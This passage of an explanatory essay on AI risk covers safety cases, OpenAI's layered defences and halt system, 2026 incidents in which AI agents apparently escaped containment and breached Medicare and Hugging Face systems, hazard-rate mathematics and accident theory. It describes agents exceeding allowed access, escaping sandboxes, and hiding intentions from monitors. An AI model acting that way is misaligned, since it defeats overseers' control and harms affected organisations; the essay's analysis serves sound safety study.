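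The researchers want a measure of common-cause failure, which here means the testing tools missing the same defects. If they do, using all of them catches no more than using one. The researchers also noticed that this could happen unintentionally, because the tools may share the coding agent's blind spots if the agent helps to write them.

If RobotCorp confirmed that the agent was scheming, it would suspend the agent and withdraw everything the agent had written since the last version known to be clean. This would not fix code already running in robots the company had sold, so RobotCorp would also audit those robots and recall them if necessary. Until an updated agent passed the checks again, it could propose changes to the software but not add them.

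The team found that it could not support a decision to permit use of the agent, so it replaced that decision with a smaller one, whether to pay for more work on the controls. The method exposed how little evidence there was, which counts in its favour. But the study demonstrates only how to set a limit on AI risk, without showing that any AI meets one.

### OpenAI's layers and halt system

OpenAI uses some of the same ideas in practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes "defense in depth" from a model's training to its release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the defense has four layers: training the model to behave as its developers intend, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring it so that people can step in.

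The balance between the layers changes over three stages. During research, OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on a model's training to prevent harm, so it keeps the model off the internet and watches it. Employees then use the model for real work, giving it access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, which OpenAI calls a large change in risk. Public release comes last, after outside testing for the most capable models. Before each move, a safety review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

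The halt system is called Control Room. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a model's output ends 35 seconds after a decision to stop its job. The delay arises because the computers that run the models store permission to run for a short time before checking it again. Output also stops if the system itself breaks down, much as a train's air brakes come on when the air pressure drops. 日本時事新聞 explained that the system works on those computers, so it does not depend on each researcher having written a stop function into a program.

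OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but it was still working on a framework for them.

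The numbers in these examples have very different foundations:

| Figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| One serious airliner accident per million flight hours | Accident records |
| One in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic fault | An allocation that assumes a hundred such faults |
| 1 in 10,000 over three months for RobotCorp | A chosen limit with no derivation |
| 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 40,000 for kinds of harm at RobotCorp | Equal division of that limit |
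| 35 seconds to halt a model's output at OpenAI | The design of the halt system, counting from the decision to stop |

Only the first row is a measured frequency of harm. The 35-second figure describes how fast a real safeguard works, which is little evidence of how often it will be needed.

OpenAI's four layers may also be less separate than they look. Monitoring works best when a model writes out its reasoning, including any intention to cheat. If a model's training went wrong and it also learned to leave such intentions out of its written reasoning, two layers would be weakened at once.

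### Whether anyone can recover from the first failure

The main objection is that people can recover from a failure only if they are still able to act. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can experiment safely only before an AI is powerful enough to defeat humanity, but their methods have to work afterward. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach once it is in space. Yudkowsky's 2001 design similarly required a first version with no unrecoverable errors.

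The scale of the harm also makes it hard to apply risk limits from ordinary engineering. RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 10,000 covers harms as small as one death. The same probability of killing all eight billion people would mean 800,000 expected deaths every three months.

In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, the American AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that developers must get the first critical attempt right, but he expected them to learn a good deal beforehand from experiments and failures with weaker systems. He still thought the overall danger was serious. Clara Collier, reviewing the 2025 book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that its claim of a single chance depends on a sudden leap in AI capability, which the book does not properly argue for. If progress is gradual, people should see smaller failures first.

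Max Harms of MIRI answered Collier that the book's argument does not need a sudden leap. However gradually AI improves, there will be a first time that an AI could win a conflict with humanity, and nobody can rehearse that occasion exactly. Harms is right about this, but practice can still help, as it does before a surgeon's first operation on a living patient. How much it helps depends on how much of it carries over to the new situation.

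In aviation, much of what engineers learn from failures in small aircraft applies to large ones, because metal fatigue works the same way in both. Lessons from weak AI systems may not carry over as well to stronger ones. A weak AI with bad aims may misbehave openly and get caught, whereas a stronger one may see that it is wiser to wait. If developers correct a fault in one model and see no sign of it in the next, either the correction worked or the new model has become better at hiding the fault. Developers can learn from weaker systems only if they can tell which of these happened.

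Safeguards can also suppress the small failures that would have taught people something, a worry close to the one behind Cappelen and colleagues' climber. A good layered system avoids some of this by recording near misses. If two checks miss a bad invoice and the third catches it, people can learn about the weakness in the first two before it causes any harm.

The RobotCorp researchers also considered Yudkowsky and Soares's argument and concluded that stakes this high would call for a design that makes catastrophe less likely in the first place, together with strong, independent layers of defence. But they acknowledged that the concepts behind such a design might be inadequate for a superintelligent AI. In that case, the layers would share a flaw that nobody had thought of.

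OpenAI's stated policy is closer to Christiano's view. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends agreeing on safeguards now, "learning from experience" and strengthening the rules as AI becomes more capable. Two events in 2026 give some idea of how well this approach works with current systems.

### The Medicare breach

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), drawing on reports in the *Guardian* and elsewhere, says the agent made the server run its instructions through a public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent reached four government systems in all. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported that it had accessed both public and non-public files.

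OpenAI did not discover this until mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and testing because of another incident. In July, its models had escaped their isolation during a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bot Mutiny recounted that OpenAI emailed the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the earlier breach. The five-paragraph email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency told Australia's cyber-intelligence service on September 15 and first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22.

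Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) described delays within the government too.

Albanese considered the direct effects minor, so this was a recoverable failure. But nobody noticed it for about two months, and recovery could not begin until somebody did. The damage stayed small because of what the agent happened to do, not because OpenAI or the government limited it. A more skilled agent with harmful aims could have used those two months to copy itself to other machines or hide what it had done. The breach therefore offers little reassurance about stronger systems. It shows that a recovery plan can fail at the first step, detection,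 even when the AI makes no special effort to hide.

OpenAI's response to the July incident gives some support to the view that developers learn from failures. The incident led OpenAI to search its records, where it found the June breach. By September 16 the company had disclosed six more incidents and was introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

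### The September pause

OpenAI had already slowed down once. As 日本時事新聞 reported, it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, the company promised tighter security and more monitoring after the Hugging Face incident.

On September 20, another agent got out by a different route. During a training task that involved searching for information, it used a gap in DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. But the agent ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. The kill switch failed, according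 to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

These times are measurements, unlike the probabilities in the RobotCorp study, but they come from a single incident. Detection was far quicker than in June, which is consistent with OpenAI having learned from its earlier failures. Stopping the agent was the weak point, because it took more than two hours after a person started looking. A 35-second halt shortens only the delay after someone decides to stop the agent. OpenAI's current rules address the delay before that decision by stopping a job automatically when monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet.

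OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated. It closed the gap at two layers, so that a mistake in one would not reopen it. The pause shows that a leading developer can interrupt its most valuable work for eleven days over an incident with no reported serious harm. But the pause was voluntary, and the episode does not show that OpenAI or a competitor would accept one lasting a year.

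The September escape also came only a month after the company announced stronger security. The company had closed one gap but left another open. That is normal in engineering and tolerable as long as each escape is harmless, but if an AI could do irreversible damage on its first escape, the remaining gaps matter more than the number already closed.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes setting the company's strongest models to attack its new defences. The models found ways out, including new paths to the internet and escapes from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to seal a program in. This is the most useful form of learning from weaker systems, because people cause the failures deliberately and watch them happen. But it depends on the models reporting what they find, and it can reveal only the gaps that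 present models are able to discover.

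## When repeated exposure makes harm certain, and when it does not

OpenAI closed several gaps in its defences during 2026, and each repair should have made the next escape less likely. Repairs like these can prevent a disaster for good or only postpone it, depending on how fast the hazard rate falls, and school algebra is enough to find the threshold.

### The survival product

Suppose the payments assistant has a 1 percent chance of emptying the account in its first year and, if it gets through that year, a 2 percent chance in its second. Its chance of getting through both is 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97 percent. If the hazard rates are *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, the chance of no failure in *n* periods is

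(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ)

The periods don't have to be independent, because each hazard rate is already the chance of failure given no earlier failure.

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) used this product to ask how the data on a hard drive, a species or a civilisation could last for ever. A constant hazard rate above zero rules that out, so the rate has to fall, and fall fast enough. As long as each rate is below 1, the product shrinks to zero exactly when the rates add up to infinity.

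To see why an infinite total makes failure certain, note that (1 − *h*)(1 + *h*) = 1 − *h*², which is never more than 1. Dividing by 1 + *h* shows that 1 − *h* is at most 1/(1 + *h*). The whole product is therefore at most

1 / [(1 + *h*₁)(1 + *h*₂) … (1 + *h*ₙ)]

Multiplying out the denominator gives 1 + *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ plus other nonnegative terms. The chance of survival is therefore at most 1/(1 + *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ). If the sum of the rates grows without limit, the chance of survival shrinks to zero.

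Now suppose the rates have a finite sum. The chance of survival starts at 1, and each period removes a fraction *h* of whatever is left, so the total loss is at most the sum of the rates. This limit tells us nothing if the sum is more than 1, but because the sum is finite, the rates after some date add up to less than a half. A system that reaches that date has at least an even chance of never failing. Its chance of reaching the date is the product of finitely many survival chances, each above zero, so its overall chance of lasting forever is also above zero.

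The Borel–Cantelli lemmas are a closely related pair of results. If the probabilities of a list of events have a finite sum, the chance that infinitely many of the events happen is zero. If the events are independent and the sum is infinite, infinitely many of them happen with probability one. Neither lemma quite suits disasters, because a single disaster could be fatal even when infinitely many are ruled out. The survival product is more useful because it can be used to determine whether there might be none at all.

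### A lemma for Murphy's law

Steel (2014), in *Reflections on the extinction–explosion dichotomy*, proved a result about population extinction and suggested that one might view it as a simple formulation of Murphy's law. If, at every date, a system that has not yet failed has at least a fixed chance *ε* > 0 of failing at some point in the future, then it is certain to fail.

The proof takes three lines. Let *P* be the chance that the system ever fails and *p*ₙ the chance that it fails by date *n*. Some systems fail by then, and at least a fraction *ε* of the rest fail later, so

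*P* ≥ *p*ₙ + *ε*(1 − *p*ₙ)

As *n* grows, *p*ₙ approaches *P*, and the inequality becomes *P* ≥ *P* + *ε*(1 − *P*), which holds only if *P* = 1.

This lemma helps defenders of the eventual-failure argument because it assumes less than the argument's second line, which requires the hazard rate to stay above a fixed level in every period. Suppose an AI is perfectly safe except on one day each decade, when engineers replace its software and it has a 1 percent chance of failing. Its hazard rate is zero nearly all the time, so the second line is false, but the AI will still fail eventually. To avoid the lemma's conclusion, a critic has to show that the chance of *any* future failure shrinks towards zero as the clean record gets longer.

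"Certain" here means having a probability of one. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) describes the chance that an endless series of coin tosses comes up tails at some point as "a near certainty, but not guaranteed". An endless run of heads is logically possible, but its probability is zero in standard probability theory.

### Rates that fall fast enough and rates that do not

Five patterns of yearly hazard rate show how much the speed of the fall matters.

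| Yearly hazard rate | Sum over all years | Chance of failure in the first century | Chance of failure ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent every year | Infinite | 63 percent | 100 percent |
| 1 percent, then a hundredth lower each year | 1 | 47 percent | 63 percent |
| 1 percent, then a tenth lower each year | 0.1 | 9.5 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on | Infinite | 99 percent | 100 percent |
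| 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on | Infinite | 50 percent | 100 percent |

In the second and third rows, each rate is a fixed fraction of the one before, so the sum is the first rate divided by the yearly reduction. If a starting rate of 0.01 falls by a tenth each year, the sum is 0.01/0.1, or 0.1. Eubanks expresses this as "years at risk". A system whose danger falls by a tenth each year faces about as much risk over all time as it would in ten years at its starting rate. If the danger falls by a hundredth each year, the equivalent is a hundred years.

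In the fourth row, failure is certain even though the rate falls every year towards zero. The probability of surviving *n* years is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which cancels to 1/(*n* + 1) and shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The rates also add up to infinity, although slowly: 1/3 + 1/4 is more than a half, as is the sum of the next four terms, the sum of the eight after that, and so on.

Harm is no longer certain if the risk falls slightly faster. If the risks in successive periods are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance that harm never occurs is exactly one half.

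The second and fifth rows are the hardest to tell apart. In both, the yearly chance of failure starts at 1 percent and is about 0.99 percent in the second year. After a century, 47 percent of systems in the second row and 50 percent in the fifth would have failed. Someone with a hundred years of records from a few dozen systems could not tell the two patterns apart. Yet more than a third of the systems in the second row never fail, while all of those in the fifth eventually do. Whether failure is certain therefore depends on what happens after any record ends.

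### A million uses and a thousand copies

A period can be a single use instead of a year. If an AI has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is about 63 percent. The same figure recurs because the rates add up to about 1 in each case. When the individual rates are small, the chance of at least one failure is close to 1 − *e*^(−*s*), where *s* is the sum of the rates and *e* is about 2.718. When *s* is 1, this equals 1 − 1/2.718, or about 0.63.

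A rare fault is hard to find before release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If a failure occurs once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing it, while a billion queries should produce about a thousand such failures.

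Jones and colleagues also give each query its own probability of causing harm, which makes the total risk 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ). They find that much of the risk often comes from a few queries. Suppose that out of a million queries, ten each have a 10 percent chance of causing harm and the rest have none. The average risk per query is one in a million and the total risk is about 65 percent, but a developer who finds and blocks those ten queries removes all of it.

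Treating each use of an AI as an independent trial is often a mistake when every use relies on the same model. A company might run 1,000 copies of an AI, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing tomorrow. If the copies fail independently, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one fails, and probably only one or two will. If they all have the same flaw and meet the same trigger, the chance of any failure is only 1 in 1,000, but a failure would affect all 1,000 copies. The expected number of failures is one in either case. Assuming independence when the copies share a flaw therefore overestimates the chance of any failure and underestimates how many copies would fail at once.

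Experiments suggest that copies do tend to make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small language model bet on the answers to questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. For *N* copies with correlation *ρ*, the researchers counted the equivalent number of independent forecasters as

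*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Asking ten copies of the same model was worth about as much as asking 1.4 independent forecasters, and asking forty was worth hardly more. This figure measures the gain from pooling the copies' opinions, not the number of chances for disaster, so it doesn't belong in the survival product.

Using models from different companies may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

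Shared flaws do the most damage when safety depends on at least one copy surviving. Eubanks imagines someone storing data on hard drives that each have a 50 percent chance of failing every year. The person starts with one drive, adds another each year and rebuilds any that fail. If the drives fail independently, the data has a 29 percent chance of lasting forever. But any constant yearly chance of losing all the drives at once, however small, makes the eventual loss of the data certain. The same applies to a plan in which several AIs keep one another in check.

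Copies of one model can still count as many trials if they work in different circumstances. A flaw that appears only when an invoice has two currencies and a missing date may stay hidden for years in one office, but it will show up quickly when copies run in a million offices.

### When nobody knows the rate

The examples so far assume a known hazard rate, but nobody knows the rate for a new AI. Suppose an expert is 90 percent confident that a system has no dangerous flaw, and thinks a flawed system would have a 1 percent chance of failing each year. The chance that the system fails is then about 6 percent over the first century, and it approaches 10 percent but never exceeds it, however long people use the system.

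The expert's average rate starts at 0.1 percent a year but falls as systems survive. It is easy to treat that average as constant, which would wrongly make failure certain in the end. If 900 of a thousand systems are sound and 100 have the flaw, then after a century without interference all the sound ones are still running, along with about 37 of the flawed ones. A system with a clean record of a hundred years therefore has about a 4 percent chance of being flawed, down from 10 percent. After three centuries the chance is about half a percent. The expert has good reason to be more confident in each survivor, even though no system has improved.

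Statisticians have shown that when a group mixes members with different constant failure rates, its overall failure rate always falls with time, as *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) recounts. This can look like progress when no member has improved. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that AI agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. Under that rule, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a 50 percent chance becomes 25 percent. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They may have been better at correcting their mistakes, but Ord notes that mixing strong and weak performers would produce the same pattern even if each had a constant failure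 rate. Similarly, a falling accident rate across many AI systems might mean only that the worst ones have already failed.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, wrote down the general formula for safety-critical software. If *q* is the chance that the software has no dangerous fault, and *p* is its chance of failing on each use if it does have one, the chance of getting through *n* uses is

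*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, but *q* does not change, so if *q* is 90 percent, the chance of survival never drops below 90 percent.

That protection disappears if the better possibility still carries a small risk. If the expert gives 90 percent to a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure each year, instead of to "no flaw", eventual failure is certain. The difference between a zero rate and a nearly zero one matters only in the very long run, since over the first century it raises the risk only from about 6 percent to about 7.

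Someone with no idea what the rate is may treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Pierre-Simon Laplace's formula then puts the chance of failure at 1/2 for the first use, 1/3 for the second if the first goes well, then 1/4, and so on. This is the sequence that falls forever and still makes failure certain, because spreading belief evenly over every possible rate gives no probability to a rate of exactly zero. A sceptic who is sure that no powerful AI could be free of dangerous flaws, and that its flaws will stay as dangerous as they are now, is right to conclude that it will fail, but anyone who gives even a modest chance to a flawless system should reject that certainty. The two disagree about the flaws, which the probability calculation cannot settle.

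Rushby and colleagues think this reasoning explains how regulators can approve a new airliner. An aircraft type may make a hundred million flights or more over its lifetime, but it has made only about a thousand before approval, far too few to support a prediction for its whole lifetime. Regulators can settle for confidence in the first few months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months go well, regulators have better evidence for the next few, when the fleet is larger. An AI company could expand access to a model in the same way. But the method assumes that a failure in the early months is survivable and that the software doesn't change after those months.

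A cautious assessor might also state only partial beliefs about the failure rate, such as the chance that it lies within certain ranges. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest chance of future trouble-free operation that fits those beliefs and the record so far. This lowest chance rises with each successful use and falls with each failure. The calculation assumes that uses are independent and have one fixed failure rate, and they warn that even small departures from this assumption can have a large effect.

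No one can tell from an AI's record whether it is safe or waiting until it is strong enough to win a conflict, because it would behave the same way until then in either case.

### Risk per month and risk per step

Some dangers grow with time and others with each new development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the distinction in 2014, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) illustrates it with asteroids and superintelligence. The danger of an asteroid strike builds up for as long as people remain vulnerable to one. The danger from the first superintelligent AI comes mostly when it is created or just after, whenever that is.

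*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how fast companies should develop AI, taking into account both state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger of having an AI of a given capability in use, and it accumulates every month. Step hazard is the danger of training a more capable AI, and it accumulates with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company plans ten steps that each carry a 2 percent risk of harm, and that its current AI adds 0.1 percent a month. The steps add up to 0.2 however long they take. If the company finishes in 20 months, the months add 0.02, and the overall chance of harm is about 20 percent. If it takes 200 months, they add 0.2, and the chance rises to about 33 percent, so going slowly increases the risk. A pause would stop the risk from new steps while it lasted, but the existing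 AI would keep adding 0.1 percent a month.

Slowing down helps if people use the time to make AI safer. In Gan's model, safety research lowers both kinds of hazard for every later AI. In the main scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. Pausing for a year at the start adds a little state hazard but cuts all later hazard by nearly two thirds, which lowers the overall risk to 40 percent.

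Both percentages come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan set the productivity of safety research so that the pause would produce the 40 percent. He states that the scenario's numbers are not estimates, and he cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the danger at 5 to 10 percent. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), treats 75 percent as the top of a range and repeats the main calculation with 25 percent. The model is useful for seeing how the two hazards respond to speed, but it gives no evidence of how dangerous AI is.

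The eventual-failure argument depends on different assumptions for state hazard and step hazard. With state hazard, endless time is enough to make harm certain if the rate does not fall toward zero. With step hazard, the passage of time adds no risk by itself, so there must also be endlessly many steps whose risks do not shrink quickly. If AI capability levels off, or people decide to stop at some level, the number of steps is finite and so is their total risk.

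Stopping technological development can also make catastrophe certain. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models technology in general and reaches the same condition for long-run survival, that total future hazard must be finite. If the world stops permanently at a level of technology with a constant hazard above zero, catastrophe will eventually occur. If later technology is safer, it is better to get through the dangerous period quickly. A 2025 version of the paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

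Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper also shows how this can go wrong when progress is uneven. In one example, protective measures that don't depend on the speed-up divide the hazard rate by roughly the square of the time elapsed, while technology raises it. If technology's effect grows more slowly than in proportion to time, the total hazard is finite and survival is possible. If the effect grows somewhat faster than that, the hazard rate may still fall every year, yet catastrophe is certain. Evidence that AI is getting safer each year therefore doesn't show that it is getting safer fast enough. Where the risk comes from the technological steps themselves, speed may not matter at all. They compare this case to Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger sooner doesn't change the odds on each pull, and the only way to lower the total risk is to pull it fewer times.

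### Retirement and replacement

No company will run the same AI forever. A system with a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 a year that retires after 30 years has a total risk of about 0.3 percent, even if it would eventually have failed had people kept it running. Aviation rules also concern a finite period, the lifetime of all aircraft of one type.

Replacing the system brings the problem back, because each successor adds its own risk. If every generation of AI has a 10 percent chance of disaster over its lifetime, the chance over ten generations is 65 percent, and it approaches certainty as more generations follow. If each generation instead has half the risk of the one before (10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on), the chance over all generations is only about 19 percent.

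Frequent replacement can also undo the benefit of experience. An AI might start with a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, which then falls by a tenth each year as its operators fix its faults. If it stays in service forever, it has a 9.5 percent chance of ever failing. But if the company replaces it every year with a new model that has new faults and starts again at 1 percent, the rate never falls and failure is certain in the long run. The long-run risk therefore depends on how much of the learning carries over from one model to the next. Companies now release new models every few months, so any one model has little record of long use.

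If the yearly chance of failure is constant and above zero, failure is certain given unlimited time, but the size of that chance determines how soon it is likely. At 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through a thousand years without failure is about 1 in 23,000. At one in a billion a year, the risk over the next million years is only 0.1 percent. A government deciding whether to allow an AI would learn much more from the size of the yearly chance than from the fact that it is above zero.

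### Why Murphy's law still works as a design rule

An AI's ability to do harm means only that its hazard rate might be above zero. Even if the rate stays above zero forever, there can be more than a 90 percent chance that nothing ever goes wrong, provided the rate falls fast enough. The eventual-failure argument therefore rests on the claim that it does not. Anyone making that claim has to identify what keeps the rate up, such as new faults in each new model, attackers who keep finding fresh weaknesses, or a limit on how reliable human overseers can be. Accident records and tests are needed to find out whether real rates fall.

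Murphy's law is still good advice for a designer who rejects the claim that harm is certain. An engineer who assumes that a part will fail, and designs the system so that its failure does no harm, removes one source of risk. This is worth doing whether or not the total hazard, summed over all future years, is finite. If the hazard rate is a constant 1 percent a year, cutting it to a tenth still leaves failure certain eventually, but the time until the chance of failure reaches one half rises from 69 years to nearly 700. If the rate starts at 1 percent and falls by a hundredth of its value each year, the same cut lowers the chance of ever failing from 63 percent to about 10 percent.

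## What accident records and testing show about failure rates

Algebra shows how fast a hazard rate must fall for a system to have any chance of lasting forever. Checking whether a real rate falls that fast requires evidence, and most of the good evidence comes from technologies older than AI: nuclear power, airliners and safety-critical software. Their records are a fair guide to accidents, but because those machines have no aims of their own, the records don't reliably show how an AI would behave if it were working against the people in charge of it.

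### Normal accidents

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another too fast, and with too little slack, for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because staff have time to fix problems such as a mix-up over exam rooms, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow put nuclear power stations near the extreme of both complexity and coupling.

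His main example was Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves on their pipes closed, and a repair tag covered one of the lights that would have shown this. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the valve was sent the signal to close, and the operators thought this meant it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps came on automatically to replace it, but the operators cut them back because their instruments seemed to show too much water in the system. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

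Each of these faults was ordinary, but Perrow thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to have foreseen the combination. He doubted that adding safety devices would help, because the relief valve was itself one and each new device adds complexity. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) add in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that two pressure gauges disagreed, which confused the operators further. They expect the same trouble from tools that explain an AI's behaviour, since an AI that gives a misleading reason for a malfunction is harder to repair than one that reports only that it has malfunctioned.

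Perrow called accidents "normal" because he thought their possibility was built into complex, tightly coupled systems and could not be removed by taking care. Normal accidents can still be rare. He compared them to death, which is normal even though each person dies only once. His argument is a reason to think the hazard rate stays above zero, but it doesn't establish how far above. A plant that will melt down about once in ten years and a plant that will do so about once in a million years both have normal accidents in Perrow's sense.

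Although Perrow thought accidents in such systems were inevitable, he wanted to abandon only some of them. He weighed the harm the worst accident could do against what the technology was worth and how hard it would be to replace. He wanted to give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power, but he thought modest efforts could make chemical plants and air travel safer.

### Organisations that seldom fail

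A group at the University of California, Berkeley, that included the political scientist Todd La Porte studied organisations that ran dangerous, complicated systems year after year with hardly any serious accidents, and tried to work out how they did it. The group looked at air traffic control, a nuclear power station and two American aircraft carriers. On a carrier, jets land in quick succession on a moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons, and much of the crew is about twenty years old and will soon leave. Yet anyone on deck who sees a danger can stop a landing, whatever their rank.

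Perrow had argued that no organisation can cope with tight coupling and complexity at once. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time to argue, while complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement. High-reliability organisations seem to manage both. According to Williams and Yampolskiy's summary of the research, they leave decisions to the people nearest the problem but centralise goals, procedures and attitudes to safety. They also keep backups and constantly rehearse emergencies.

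The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of near misses in the archives, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war had seemed to favour the Berkeley group. Around midnight on October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Linked alarms rang at other bases. The one at Volk Field in Wisconsin had been wired wrongly, so pilots there heard the signal to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors and believed war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

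As at Three Mile Island, a safeguard had caused the danger. Sagan also found that military organisations often hid such incidents or explained them away, which is a serious reason to doubt that they learn from them.

La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man, since the Berkeley group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. The group had described how some organisations did much better than anyone could reasonably expect. La Porte thought that its work and Perrow's complemented each other, and Williams and Yampolskiy quote him as valuing normal-accident studies because they counter the "naive, perhaps wistful or short-sighted" views of decision-makers. Both camps therefore agreed that accidents remain possible, but they differed about how rare an organisation can make them, and neither had measured a rate.

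Williams and Yampolskiy also describe a later attempt to reconcile the theories by taking time into account. It compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes move. However many slices there are, holes in all of them will eventually line up, but this may take much longer than the life of the system, in which case "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes". It is surprising that Yampolskiy relays this argument, because he holds elsewhere that every security system will eventually fail.

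The same account suggests why the wait for an accident might get shorter. A good record makes people complacent, and staff drift away from written procedures because the shortcuts work. When an emergency then requires them to coordinate, they no longer know how. If that is right, an organisation's hazard rate may be rising while its record looks best.

### The fall in airliner crashes

Commercial aviation is the strongest case of a sustained fall in a failure rate. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, counted 4 fatal accidents in about 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, or 0.11 per million departures (about one flight in 9 million). In 1959, near the start of the jet age, the rate for commercial jets was more than 35 per million, or about one flight in 28,000, according to Boeing data cited by the Flight Safety Foundation. Ten years later it was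 below 5 per million. The two series do not cover exactly the same flights, but that could not explain a difference of this size. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* reports a 60 percent fall over the past two decades.

A single year's figures mean much less. ICAO's count dropped from 10 fatal accidents in 2024 to 4 in 2025, but if the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18 percent of the time. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts a different set of accidents and recorded a rise from 7 to 8. Deaths vary even more. ICAO (2025) reported 72 in 2023 and 296 in 2024, and there were 387 in 2025, 260 of them in one crash. Five-year averages are steadier. newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026) puts IATA's rate at one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016, and AVweb's *IATA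 Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports an improvement to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

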